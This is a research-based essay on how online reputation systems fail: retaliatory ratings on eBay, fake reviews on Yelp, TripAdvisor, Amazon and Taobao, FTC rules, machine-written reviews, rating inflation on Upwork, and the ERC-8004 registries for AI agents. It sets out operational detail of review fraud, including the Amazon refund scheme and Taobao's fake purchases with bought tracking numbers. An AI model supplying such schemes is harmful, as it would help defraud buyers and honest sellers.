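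In May 2008 eBay went further and allowed sellers to give buyers only a positive rating or none. This ended retaliation through ratings, but sellers could no longer use ratings to warn others about buyers who didn't pay, made unfounded complaints or threatened a bad rating to extract a concession. Bolton and colleagues had heard of such cases but did not consider them the critical problem.

### Did bad sellers leave or improve?

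If sellers' ratings improve after a reform like this, careless sellers may have left, which would reduce adverse selection, or they may have started to take more care, which would reduce moral hazard. Ratings alone usually can't show which happened. The reform changed how willing buyers were to complain, so the same service would have received different ratings before and after it.

Klein and colleagues could separate better service from franker ratings because eBay introduced its reforms a year apart. The May 2008 reform changed the ordinary ratings, but the star ratings were already anonymous, so buyers had no new reason to be frank in them. If a seller's stars rose after the reform, the most likely reason was better service. The researchers also followed individual sellers over time, so that bad sellers leaving eBay could not be mistaken for sellers improving.

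They drew 3,000 users from each of five categories: laptops, music players, model trains, trading cards, and food and wine. Then they collected about 15,000 feedback pages on 18 dates between June 2007 and July 2009. They counted a seller as gone after the date of the seller's last ordinary rating. The table divides sellers at the median rating just before the reform, which was 4.75 stars.

| | Below-median sellers | Above-median sellers |
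|---|---|---|
| Average stars before the reform | 4.59 | 4.81 |
| Change after the reform | +0.090 | +0.032 |
| Share leaving each month before the reform | 1.8% | 0.65% |
| Change in that share, in percentage points | +0.01 | +0.07 |

The average across all sellers rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. Because most scores lay so close together, this was equivalent to moving from about the 40th to the 60th percentile of sellers before the reform. Most of the rise came within five months. Neither change in the rate of leaving differs significantly from zero. The number of star ratings that sellers received each month, a rough guide to their sales, also did not change.

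Klein and colleagues conclude that the reform worked mainly by reducing moral hazard. Even sellers with poor ratings found it easier to behave better than to stop selling on eBay. To see what better behaviour would involve, the researchers read 470 negative comments from before the reform. Of these, 43% complained about communication, 38% about an item that never arrived, 18% about an item's condition, 12% about slow shipping and 5% about shipping charges, with some buyers giving several reasons. Answering messages takes little effort, but a seller who sends an item instead of keeping it gives up its value. The complaints about missing items therefore fit the moral hazard explanation less well, unless most of those sellers had only been disorganised.

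The reform had an effect even though buyers had already been able to criticise sellers anonymously for a year. Klein and colleagues point out that the ordinary ratings were more prominent. eBay linked the latest ones to a seller's listings, with the buyer's comments, while a low star rating was only shown as part of an average. The reform added the risk that a seller's next customer would read a specific and recent complaint.

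The share of positive ordinary ratings fell by about 0.7 percentage points immediately after the reform for users who were mainly sellers, then began to recover. It stayed the same for users who were mainly buyers. The drop looks like a backlog of honest complaints about sales made under the old rules, and the recovery looks like sellers adjusting to the new ones.

Klein and colleagues considered other explanations for the rise. Buyers might have become more generous, but the stars had barely moved in the year before the reform. Buyers might have moved their complaints from the stars to the ordinary ratings, which were now safe from retaliation, but they left slightly more star ratings per ordinary rating than before. During the same period, eBay also introduced discounts for its largest sellers and changed how it displayed listings, and the economy was getting worse. Klein and colleagues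 checked these changes and judged that none was likely to explain the rise. The timing of the rise and its concentration among poorly rated sellers support this conclusion, but the evidence would be stronger if there had been a comparable market without the reform to serve as a control.

The evidence that bad sellers did not leave is also less precise than the evidence that they improved. The share of below-median sellers leaving each month could have risen from 1.8% to as much as 2.4% without the study detecting it.

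Departing sellers' average stars fell by about 0.5% over three months relative to those of sellers who stayed. This understates the change in their service, because each average covers twelve months, of which at most three are new. If ratings arrived evenly, those from the newest three months averaged roughly a tenth of a star lower than those they replaced, a larger change than the gain from the reform.

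Klein and colleagues estimate that 40% to 50% of the variation in star ratings reflected lasting differences between sellers, and poorly rated sellers improved without catching up to the others. Designers who sort users into good and bad are therefore partly right about eBay. Scores carried information about what a seller was like, but sellers' behavior also depended on whether customers could safely complain.

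### What silence hides

Ending retaliation did not make the percentage of positive ratings much more useful. In the year to June 2009, almost all of which came after the reform, the rated users in the same sample averaged 99.5% positive ratings. At least three quarters of them had 100%, so a buyer choosing between two sellers would usually have seen two perfect records.

Fear of revenge ratings was only one reason for the missing complaints. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, note that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. A disappointed customer may want to avoid an argument or just forget the purchase. They credit this observation to Nosko and Tadelis, who proposed in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) that a measure of quality should take into account purchases that received no rating.

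Nosko and Tadelis divided a seller's positive ratings by the seller's total sales instead of total ratings. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales and received no negative ratings, but one has 70 positive ratings and the other 40. eBay would show 100% for both. The new measure gives 70% and 40%, and if the two sellers' customers are otherwise alike, the second seller probably has more unhappy customers. The comparison is less fair between sellers of different goods, since trading card collectors may enjoy rating one another more than people who buy phone chargers enjoy rating sellers.

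A field experiment on eBay's search results tested the measure. For some buyers, the ranking gave more weight to sellers who scored well on it, and those buyers were more likely to come back and buy again. Because they never saw the scores, their repeat buying is evidence that the measure picks out better sellers.

Sellers did not see the measure either, which made it harder to manipulate. But it is still one number per seller, and a seller who knew the formula could raise it without improving the service, for example by putting a card in every parcel asking for a positive rating.

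## Yelp, Amazon and Taobao: ordinary businesses that fake their ratings

A business can raise its public rating without improving anything by reviewing itself or paying other people to write reviews. Designers who sort users into good and bad are roughly right if only a few dishonest businesses do this. But if ordinary restaurants and hotels do it whenever it is profitable, Kash, Friedman and Halpern's doubts about that sorting are justified. Successful fakes look like genuine reviews, so researchers can't simply count them and have looked for indirect evidence instead.

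### Restaurants on Yelp

Yelp publishes customers' reviews of local businesses, and its software filters out reviews that look suspicious. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, used the filtered reviews of restaurants as a stand-in for fake ones. About 16% of restaurant reviews had been filtered. The filtered reviews tended to be more extreme than the rest, whether positive or negative, and they had become significantly more common over time.

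The share of reviews that were fake could be lower or higher than the 16% that were filtered. A filter that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly removed 12% of honest reviews would remove 16% of all reviews if only 5% were fake. A filter that caught 40% of fakes and wrongly removed 10% of honest reviews would remove the same share if 20% were fake. Likewise, a growing share of filtered reviews could mean more fraud or a stricter filter.

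Comparisons between restaurants are more informative, because a filter's mistakes matter less if they are equally common at every restaurant. Luca and Zervas found that restaurants were more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to fake them. Restaurants that faced more competition were more likely to receive unfavourable fake reviews.

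It makes sense that restaurants with few reviews cheat more, because each rating affects a short record much more than a long one, as on eBay. The effect of recent bad reviews is harder to reconcile with a fixed division into good and bad users, since a restaurant may be honest in March and start cheating after two bad reviews in April.

Yelp's filter may still make different mistakes for different restaurants. If it tends to flag people who have written only one review, for example, a restaurant popular with first-time reviewers will seem to have more fake reviews than it does. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and these showed the same pattern. A sting misses owners who write their own reviews, but it doesn't depend on the filter, so the agreement between the two sources is some evidence that the filter's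 mistakes didn't create the pattern.

The data show that incentives matter, but not why one struggling restaurant cheats and another in the same position does not. So Luca went further than the evidence when he told the radio station WRKF (2013) that he was surprised to find that the decision to cheat depended on competition and incentives and had nothing to do with ethics.

### Two hotel sites with different rules

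In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) detected manipulation without deciding whether any particular review was fake. They compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Faking a review was therefore much easier on TripAdvisor.

A difference between the sites proves little by itself, because their users may have different tastes. Mayzlin and colleagues also compared hotels with different reasons to cheat. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most from false reviews, and that a branded chain hotel whose owner has several hotels gains least. A traveller already knows roughly what to expect from a chain, and an owner with twenty hotels has more to lose from a scandal.

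Suppose 45% of an independent hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor give five stars, against 35% on Expedia, and a chain hotel has 36% and 31%. The independent's quality can't explain its 10-point gap, since the reviews on both sites are of the same hotel. Different audiences may explain 5 points, because the chain has a gap of that size too. The remaining 5 points are what we would expect if the independent had been posting five-star reviews of itself on TripAdvisor.

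Mayzlin and colleagues found that hotels with a strong incentive to cheat had a greater share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than other hotels did. The neighbours of these high-incentive hotels had relatively more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor.

The result for neighbours is more convincing. Independent hotels might get extra praise without any fraud if they appeal particularly to the kind of traveller who writes on TripAdvisor. It is much harder to see why guests at a chain hotel would rate it lower on TripAdvisor because the hotel next door has a different kind of owner.

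The method can't show which reviews are fake, which hotels are responsible, or how much manipulation there is in total. It underestimates manipulation because subtracting the chains' gap also subtracts any faking by the chains, and because some Expedia reviews may be fake too, since an owner can pay a friend to book a room.

### Paying for reviews on Amazon

Amazon sellers often recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into these groups for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021). Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On an average day between March and October 2020 there were about 23 groups with some 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

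A seller posts a picture of a product on Facebook and asks for reviews. The reviewer finds it on Amazon by searching for keywords, so that no link from Facebook reveals the arrangement, and pays the full price. Sellers usually ask the reviewer to wait ten days before posting a five-star review, then refund the money through PayPal. For about 15% of products, they added a cash payment averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer really buys the product, Amazon marks the review "Verified Purchase", so a comparison like the one between the hotel sites would not work here.

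Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. Most were neither new nor badly rated. Half had at least 45 reviews. They averaged 4.4 stars when the assistants first saw them, slightly more than competing products, and only 14% had fewer than four stars, compared with 19.5% of competitors. Earlier campaigns that nobody observed may have raised some of these ratings.

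He and colleagues calculated when a fake review pays for itself. For a product listed at $25, the seller refunds the price and about $1.64 in sales tax, covers a PayPal fee of about $0.73, and receives $23 from Amazon after an 8% commission. The seller therefore loses $4.37 plus the cost of the product. The table compares two products with the same price but different production costs.

| | Cheaply made | Better made |
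|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the product | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on a genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra genuine sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The seller of the cheaply made product needs less than a third as many extra sales. Once a product costs less than about 37% of its price to make, one extra sale is enough. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, but it suggests that fake reviews pay best for sellers who spend least on quality. It also suggests why Amazon sellers would seldom post false complaints about competitors. They would have to pay full price for the competitor's product, whereas a hotel owner can criticise the hotel next door on TripAdvisor for free.

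### Ratings and sales during and after a campaign

During a campaign, products' weekly average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Weekly sales, including sales to the paid reviewers, rose from about 16 units to 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results. The higher ratings began to fade after about two weeks, but the better search positions lasted much longer.

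Sellers tended to start recruiting reviewers after sales had been falling, and many also cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used an event in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products started recruiting at about that time, and the number of reviews for those products barely grew. The products' sales rank got about 22% worse, while the rank of similar products promoted at other times got about 16% better.

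This is good evidence that fake reviews sell products, though the comparison group is small. The products in that group were older and had lower ratings than the others, so the researchers matched them with similar products. The deletions also coincided with the first pandemic restrictions in the United States. Adjusting for the date removes effects common to all products, but not a surge in demand for particular goods.

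After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, sales fell and the average rating dropped below its level at the start of the campaign. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later.

Dellarocas showed in 2006 that fake reviews could in theory help buyers. Good sellers would buy most of them if each rise in a rating attracted more extra customers than the one before, and a good new product could use them to get noticed. The one-star reviews count against that explanation, especially since newer products received the most. Part of the fall in ratings may only reflect disappointment, because customers who expect a 4.5-star humidifier will be harsher on an average one. But those customers still bought a worse product than they expected from its rating.

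Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the recruiting products, compared with 23% on competing products. But half of the deleted reviews had stayed up for at least 53 days, and most campaigns lasted less than a month, so sellers had usually made their extra sales by then. He and colleagues didn't see Amazon ban sellers or lower their products in the search results.

These figures cover only sellers who recruited reviewers in groups that a research assistant could join. They do not measure what share of all Amazon sellers buy reviews, and they leave out sellers who recruit through friends or more private channels.

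### Buying sales on Taobao

On Taobao, China's largest marketplace for small sellers, a store earned one point for each completed sale with a good rating, so a small industry developed to fake sales. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues infiltrated five websites where sellers hired people to pretend to buy. In two months in early 2014, more than 11,000 sellers posted 219,165 of these jobs, for goods priced at about $3.5 million in total.

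The seller deposits the price of the goods and a fee with the website. A worker, often using an old Taobao account to avoid suspicion, searches for the item, looks at three other stores, spends five minutes on the seller's page and may fake a conversation with the seller. The worker then pays through Taobao's escrow service, which holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery. The seller enters a real tracking number, bought from the website for 40 to 70 cents, but usually sends nothing. A few days later the worker confirms delivery, gives full marks and gets the money back with the fee.

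The average fee was between 28 and 38 cents, and the website kept a fifth of it. With a tracking number, a point cost roughly 70 cents to $1.10. One of the websites also offered to do everything itself if the seller handed over control of the store for a few days.

| Points added | Price | Price per point |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | $96 | $0.38 |
| 1,001 | $384 | $0.38 |
| 5,001 | $1,200 | $0.24 |
| 10,001 | $2,080 | $0.21 |

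Xu and colleagues identified 12 stores that used this service, and each got its points within a day. New stores face something like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model because buyers avoid them, but a newcomer could skip much of this by paying $96. Half of the sellers Xu and colleagues identified on the five websites had stores less than about a year and a half old.

To see how much the fake sales helped, Xu and colleagues compared clothing stores that hired workers with randomly chosen clothing stores of the same age. In four weeks, the median store that hired workers gained between 22 and 30 points, depending on its age, while the median random store gained none. Among the most successful quarter of each group, the stores that hired workers gained about ten times as much as the random stores.

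The factor of ten exaggerates the advantage over a hardworking honest seller, because about half of the random stores sold nothing all month and some of their owners may have stopped trying. But Xu and colleagues assumed that the random stores were honest, and any that secretly bought sales would make the advantage look smaller than it was.

Taobao had penalised only 89 of the 4,109 identified sellers, or 2.2%, by resetting their score to zero or closing the store. This measures detection unusually directly, because Xu and colleagues knew from the job listings that the sellers were cheating. The measurement covers a short period, and Taobao may have caught others later. On the other hand, the researchers could identify only sellers who accepted their account as a worker, and those who demanded particular kinds of account were more careful and probably harder to catch. Taobao penalised two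 of the 12 stores that had bought points in bulk, perhaps because a jump of several hundred points in a day is easier to notice.

### How many businesses cheat

If Taobao caught 2.2% of cheating sellers, it penalised about one in 46. A marketplace's list of offenders can therefore make cheating look like the work of a few bad actors even when it is common.

This evidence does not show that most businesses cheat. Taobao had more than 8.5 million sellers, so the roughly 11,000 on the five websites were about 0.13% of the total. The true share could be higher, since Xu and colleagues did not claim to have found every such website, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to be a majority. Well-known brands were almost absent from the Facebook groups, although sellers could find and join one with a simple search. These brands may have used more private channels, or they may have had too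 much to lose.

Faking reviews is an obvious trick, so these studies are a poor test of Kash, Friedman and Halpern's prediction about how tricks spread. In these studies, the businesses that cheat differ from the honest ones mostly in how much they stand to gain, as one would expect of rational users.

The ratings also remained somewhat informative. On Amazon, reviews from genuine customers pulled inflated ratings back down within weeks of a campaign's end, which could not have happened if fake reviews had crowded them out. He and colleagues consider it well established that online reviews make markets work better. Sellers would not spend $19 on a fake review if buyers had learned to ignore reviews, but buyers' trust is weaker evidence that ratings are useful than the fall in inflated ratings, because buyers can be wrong.

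The corrections come too late for someone who buys a product in the second week of a campaign, when its rating is still inflated. Honest sellers also lose, because they have to compete with scores that others have bought.

### The American rule on fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against these practices has been in effect since 21 October 2024, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). Businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist, who never used the product or who misrepresent their experience. They also may not pay for reviews on condition that these are positive or negative, as in the Facebook groups. The rule also covers insiders who hide their connection to the business, review sites that only seem independent, the suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers or likes.

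The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. But its first public action under the rule came 14 months later, when it sent ten warning letters without naming the recipients (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*).

In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children taller. According to the complaint, employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and the company offered customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews. The FTC's final order set a judgment of $4 million but required only $750,000, less than the maximum penalty for 15 fake reviews, because TruHeight and its two owners could not pay the rest.

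In May the government sued Premium Home Service, which posed as a home repair business. It employed no technicians and had created fake local listings for itself, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. The National Law Review adds that it gave its invented businesses fake five-star reviews. Two FTC cases in October also involved reviews. One concerned a company that promised to help victims of sextortion, and the other an alleged scheme to impersonate the government.

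The defendants in fake-review cases look very much like the few bad actors that designers of reputation systems expect, but regulators have reason to pursue such defendants. A company that invents repairmen does serious harm and its guilt is fairly easy to prove, while a restaurant owner who posts three reviews of his own restaurant does little harm and is hard to catch. Enforcement cases will therefore include a larger share of serious offenders than the whole population of people who fake reviews.

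In November 2026 the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including one that it suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. The settlement also covered claims about shipping, customer service and supply chains, so it is unclear how much of the money relates to reviews. Deleting genuine complaints raises an average rating, as adding false praise does, but none of the four studies of fake reviews would detect the deletions.

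American penalties are a smaller threat to sellers with no office or savings in the United States. Sherry He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those sellers were in China. Amazon can still ban the sellers in the Facebook groups or withhold their payments, so it has more power over them than the FTC does.

### Reviews written by language models

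Anyone can now use a language model to write a fluent review of a place they have never visited. In 2024 the FTC settled a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, over claims that it had let subscribers generate false reviews. The order barred Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, deciding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, as Mondaq reports. The FTC announced the decision on the same day as the ten warning letters, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).

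The decision left responsibility with the businesses that post false reviews rather than with the makers of the software. The rule depends on whether a review is true, regardless of who or what wrote it. A hotel employee who invents a stay breaks the rule even if he writes the review himself, but a customer can use a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint.

Language models probably help cheats most on sites where anyone can post, because writing a convincing text is nearly all the work of faking a review there. In the Amazon example, the $19.37 pays for the product, tax and fees, so getting the text for free would save the seller almost nothing. The Taobao workers spent much of their time searching, browsing and pretending to chat, so having a model write their reviews would not have saved them much time either.

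Language models also remove poor English as a clue that a review is fake. He and colleagues explain that sellers paid American customers for reviews because Amazon's software more easily caught those written by bots or by foreign workers with poor English. Other clues, such as length, were already unreliable across sites. Yelp was less likely to filter long reviews, while the reviews that Amazon deleted were longer than average and had more photographs.

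The detection figures for Taobao date from 2014 and those for Amazon from 2019–20, before text-generating tools were in common use, so they are little help in estimating how many machine-written reviews platforms catch now. Counting deleted reviews would not answer that either, because it leaves out the fake ones that platforms missed. Finding out would require learning from the sellers' side which reviews are false, as Xu and colleagues did.

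Xu and colleagues noted that a fake Taobao purchase differs from a real one only in the delivery, and proposed that Taobao work with shipping companies to detect false tracking numbers. This check does not depend on the wording of a review, but it would not have worked on Amazon, where the parcel really arrived and the only sign of fraud was a refund the seller sent through PayPal.

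## Upwork: ratings that rise until they say little

Sellers on Amazon and Taobao paid for false praise, and sellers on eBay punished honest complaints, but a score can lose information even when nobody does either. Upwork is a website where clients hire freelancers, such as programmers and translators, to work remotely. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied its ratings from 2007 to 2016. They describe the site only as a large online labour market, but Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, identify it as oDesk, Upwork's former name.

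Clients rated six aspects of each job, such as skill and communication, from 1 to 5, and the site combined these into one rating. Both sides had 14 days to rate each other. Neither saw the other's rating until both had submitted one or the time ran out, so a freelancer could not retaliate for a bad rating by giving one in return. About 82% of clients left a rating.

In early 2007 the average rating on Upwork was 3.74, and 33% of jobs received a full five stars. By May 2016 the average was 4.85, and 85% of jobs received five stars. Ratings of 3 or below had almost disappeared. Average ratings also rose in all four of the other marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues studied, including one for renting homes and another for freelance work.

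### Better work or lower standards

Ratings may have risen because clients became happier as freelancers gained experience and poor ones left. To check whether a changing mix of users or jobs could explain the rise, Filippas and colleagues looked separately at first-time clients, first-time freelancers, experienced users, clients and freelancers who had worked together before, jobs worth less than $100, jobs worth more than $1,000 and the two most common kinds of work. Ratings rose in much the same way in every group.

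Work could still have improved within each group, so the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a program on early reviews to predict a client's star rating from the written comment. Between 2006 and 2016 the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the program predicted an average of only 4.25 from the 2016 comments. Happier clients account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise, and lower standards for the other 0.61, or 67.7%. With a program trained on a larger set of later reviews, the share due to lower standards was 56.6%.

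A simpler check gave a similar result. Clients who called the work "terrible" rated it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

These estimates assume that clients' words kept their meaning. If clients also began to write "great" where they would once have written "good", lower standards explain even more of the rise. The exact share due to lower standards is uncertain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, put it at 35–45% or more, and the version published in 2022 (Filippas et al.) attributes "much of" the rise to inflation.

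### Frank in private, kind in public

The site also began to ask clients whether they would hire the freelancer again, and told them that neither freelancers nor other clients would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave a public rating of three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost nobody gave a favourable private answer and a low public rating.

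From June 2014, clients answered the private question by rating how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell, while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly.

Kash, Friedman and Halpern's critique concerns users who choose whether to provide good service. Upwork's clients similarly chose whether to rate service honestly. Each rater in the EigenTrust and Cairn simulations was always honest or always dishonest, but on Upwork the same client judging the same job was frank when the answer could do no harm and generous when it could. The share of raters who praise regardless of the service, *q* in the earlier formula for a poor server's ratings, therefore depended on who would read the rating.

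### How leniency feeds on itself

A freelancer with a low public rating can lose work. According to Upwork's *How we use client feedback to maintain marketplace quality*, the site now stops freelancers from taking new contracts if several clients are dissatisfied with them. Clients feel guilty about giving low ratings or expect the freelancer to complain. They gain little from being strict, so some of them rate the work higher than they think it deserves.

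Rounding up raises the average, which changes what the other ratings mean. Suppose ten clients rate ten jobs in each of three periods, and the quality of the work never changes.

| Quality of the work | Number of jobs | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Fair | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Poor | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average rating** | | **3.7** | **4.1** | **4.8** |

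In the first period, a four-star rating is above average. In the second, clients who received fair or poor work add a star out of kindness, which leaves four stars slightly below average. Clients who received good work don't want to rate it below average, so in the third period they give five stars. Four stars is then the lowest rating anyone receives, and a client who still gives four stars for good work makes the freelancer look as bad as those who did fair or poor work.

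Filippas and colleagues model how a client decides whether to rate a bad job honestly. The client gets a benefit *b* from telling the truth but bears a fraction *c* of the freelancer's resulting loss of pay, Δ*w*, and so gives an honest rating only if *b* is greater than *c*Δ*w*.

However, their basic model doesn't produce the growing harm in the example. Suppose 90% of freelancers are capable and satisfy 80% of their clients, while the rest satisfy 20%. If every client is honest, the probability that a freelancer is capable is 97% after a good rating and 69% after a bad one. If only one dissatisfied client in ten is honest, the probability after a good rating falls to 91%, but after a bad rating it stays at 69%, because a bad rating still means one bad job. The penalty for a bad rating therefore shrinks from 28 percentage points to 21.

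The harm can grow in an extended version, where some work is so bad that every client reports it. Suppose the less capable freelancers do such work on a tenth of their jobs. When only one client in ten reports ordinary bad work, many bad ratings come from the worst work. The probability that a freelancer with a bad rating is capable then falls to 51%, and the penalty is 40 points. Leniency about ordinary bad work makes each bad rating more damaging because clients still report the worst work.

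### Publishing the private scores

In March 2015 the site began to show future clients an average of each freelancer's private scores. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers could not work out which client had given which score. If clients had held back criticism only for fear of angering freelancers, this should have kept the private scores frank.

Instead, private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. The gap between the private scores and those predicted from the comments widened by 0.13 points on average. Filippas and colleagues also followed individual clients and found an immediate increase of about 0.07 and a further 0.011 each month, which would add up to about 0.2 in a year.

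That is a small change in an average that was already about 9 out of 10, but its timing and direction support the idea that clients don't want to harm freelancers, even anonymously. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that freelancers may instead have begun telling clients that the private score now mattered. Upwork also made the policy change across the whole site at once, so there was no comparison group of freelancers whose private scores stayed hidden.

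### How much information the rise destroyed

Inflation can make ratings less informative when the scale has a maximum. If every client added one star on a scale without a maximum, readers could subtract it. On Upwork, ratings piled up at five stars, so even readers who knew about the inflation couldn't tell which of the 85% with five stars had done excellent work.

To measure how much information the ratings had lost, Filippas and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between freelancers. The share fell from 68% in 2007 to 30% in 2016, and the rest was noise. This comparison assumes that freelancers differed in quality as much in 2016 as in 2007. If many of the worst freelancers had left, the share would have fallen even if clients had rated honestly.

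Nguyen (2026), in *Suspicious Perfection*, reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model where sellers can pay to raise their scores. As the reward for a top rating grows, almost every seller displays one. Buyers who understand this can stop overvaluing top ratings, but they still can't use them to tell those sellers apart.

Higher scores did less damage on Steam, a video game store. In October 2019, Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 21.6 million reviews of 315 games, comparing those written just before and just after the three-hour mark. After the change, about four times as many reviews appeared just above the mark as just below it, and they had become more positive.

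A score moves less as it nears its ceiling. If *R* is the share of positive reviews, a small change in the balance of praise and complaints moves the score in proportion to *R*(1 − *R*), which is 0.21 at a score of 70% and about 0.05 at 95%. The same small shift toward complaints therefore moves the higher score less than a quarter as far. Chen and colleagues tested a label with fixed boundaries, like the ones Steam displays. Just above the three-hour mark, the label responded to 42% of downturns before the change and 12% afterwards.

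Yet the reviews were almost as useful for detecting a downturn as before, because the larger number of reviews made up for the weaker signal in each. A reader who adjusted to the new scale could have recovered most of the information. A typical freelancer has far fewer ratings than a popular game, so the quantity of ratings can do less to offset leniency. Clients also know the person they are rating.

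### Changing the question

Garg and Johari tested whether different wording would make clients more discriminating. For 90 days in summer 2018, the site added an optional private question to the form clients filled in after a job. It randomly assigned clients to one of six versions or to a control group without the question. About 66,000 clients took part. The table shows four versions, all scored from 0 to 5.

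| Question | Answers, from lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| How would you rate this freelancer overall? | 0 to 5 | 4.59 |
| How would you rate this freelancer overall? | "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" | 3.65 |
| How does this freelancer compare to others you have hired? | "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| How did this freelancer compare to your expectations? | "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

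Clients gave the top answer in 80.6% of ratings on the numerical scale, but in at most 35.8% on any of the worded scales. Garg and Johari suggest this is because people dislike lying. Clients can give mediocre work 5 out of 5 without feeling dishonest, because 5 has come to mean "acceptable", but they find it harder to call the freelancer the best they have ever hired.

The worded answers also better predicted whether clients would rehire a freelancer. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired" rehired that person at 1.56 times the average rate, compared with 1.18 times for those who gave a 5. Clients almost never rehired anyone they had rated below 5 on the numerical scale, so the lower numbers did little to distinguish freelancers.

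One version told clients that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, and this barely changed the average (3.78 instead of 3.76). If guilt about harming freelancers were the main reason for generous ratings, clients should have been stricter in this version, unless they had already assumed that their answer was harmless. Habit may also matter, since the numerical question had no consequences either and still produced mostly 5s.

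Ratings on the worded scales did not noticeably rise during the 90 days, whereas the average on the numerical scale rose by about 0.3 stars in the first three months after the site introduced it in 2007. However, on three of the five worded scales, clients became more lenient by roughly a full point per 100 ratings they gave. Garg and Johari expect new clients to keep the average down. That may not happen, because first-time clients also became more generous over the years in the public ratings. Garg and Johari also acknowledge that answers may rise once they start to affect freelancers, as the private scores did in 2015.

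Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, propose asking different clients different yes-or-no questions. Suppose 40% of clients would answer yes to a question about a certain freelancer. Two such clients give 0.8 yeses on average, with a variance of 0.48. If the site instead asks one client an easier question, to which 80% would say yes, and the other a harder one, to which nobody would, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.16, so chance affects the freelancer's score less. Shan and colleagues prove that splitting a question in this way never makes rankings less accurate and usually improves them. Their proof assumes that answers depend only on the question and the quality of the work, but Upwork's clients also considered how their answers would affect the freelancer.

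### Upwork's current score

Upwork later replaced the five-star average on most of its pages with a percentage called the Job Success Score, which at first relied partly on private feedback. In December 2023 the company gave public feedback more weight, according to Upwork's *Job Success Score Update* (2023). It has since stopped asking for private ratings because users found them "unclear and confusing", according to Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients*. Clients had been franker in their private ratings, although publication had already made them less frank.

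Upwork's score also counts a job as successful if payments continue for more than 90 days, even if the client never leaves a rating. Clients are less likely to inflate this measure out of kindness, because they would have to keep paying. But Upwork calculates the score over the past 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the highest of the three, which raises scores. It describes 90% as excellent and warns freelancers below 79% that they may struggle to find new clients.

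## ERC-8004: public reputation records for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public records about AI agents. No company controls the score, whereas Upwork owns its ratings and can change the formula when freelancers learn to exploit it. The records are stored on blockchains, ledgers that many independent computers keep in agreement. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, on 29 January 2026, and reached BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

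*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three shared registries so that software agents with different owners can hire one another. For example, an agent planning a trip might get an offer from another firm's agent to translate the hotel's contract for 20 cents, when the two have never dealt with each other and no website vouches for either. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as repeating an agent's work and comparing the results. According to Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), the validation registry was still running only on test networks in late April 2026, so feedback was the only evidence of an agent's conduct that ERC-8004 offered.

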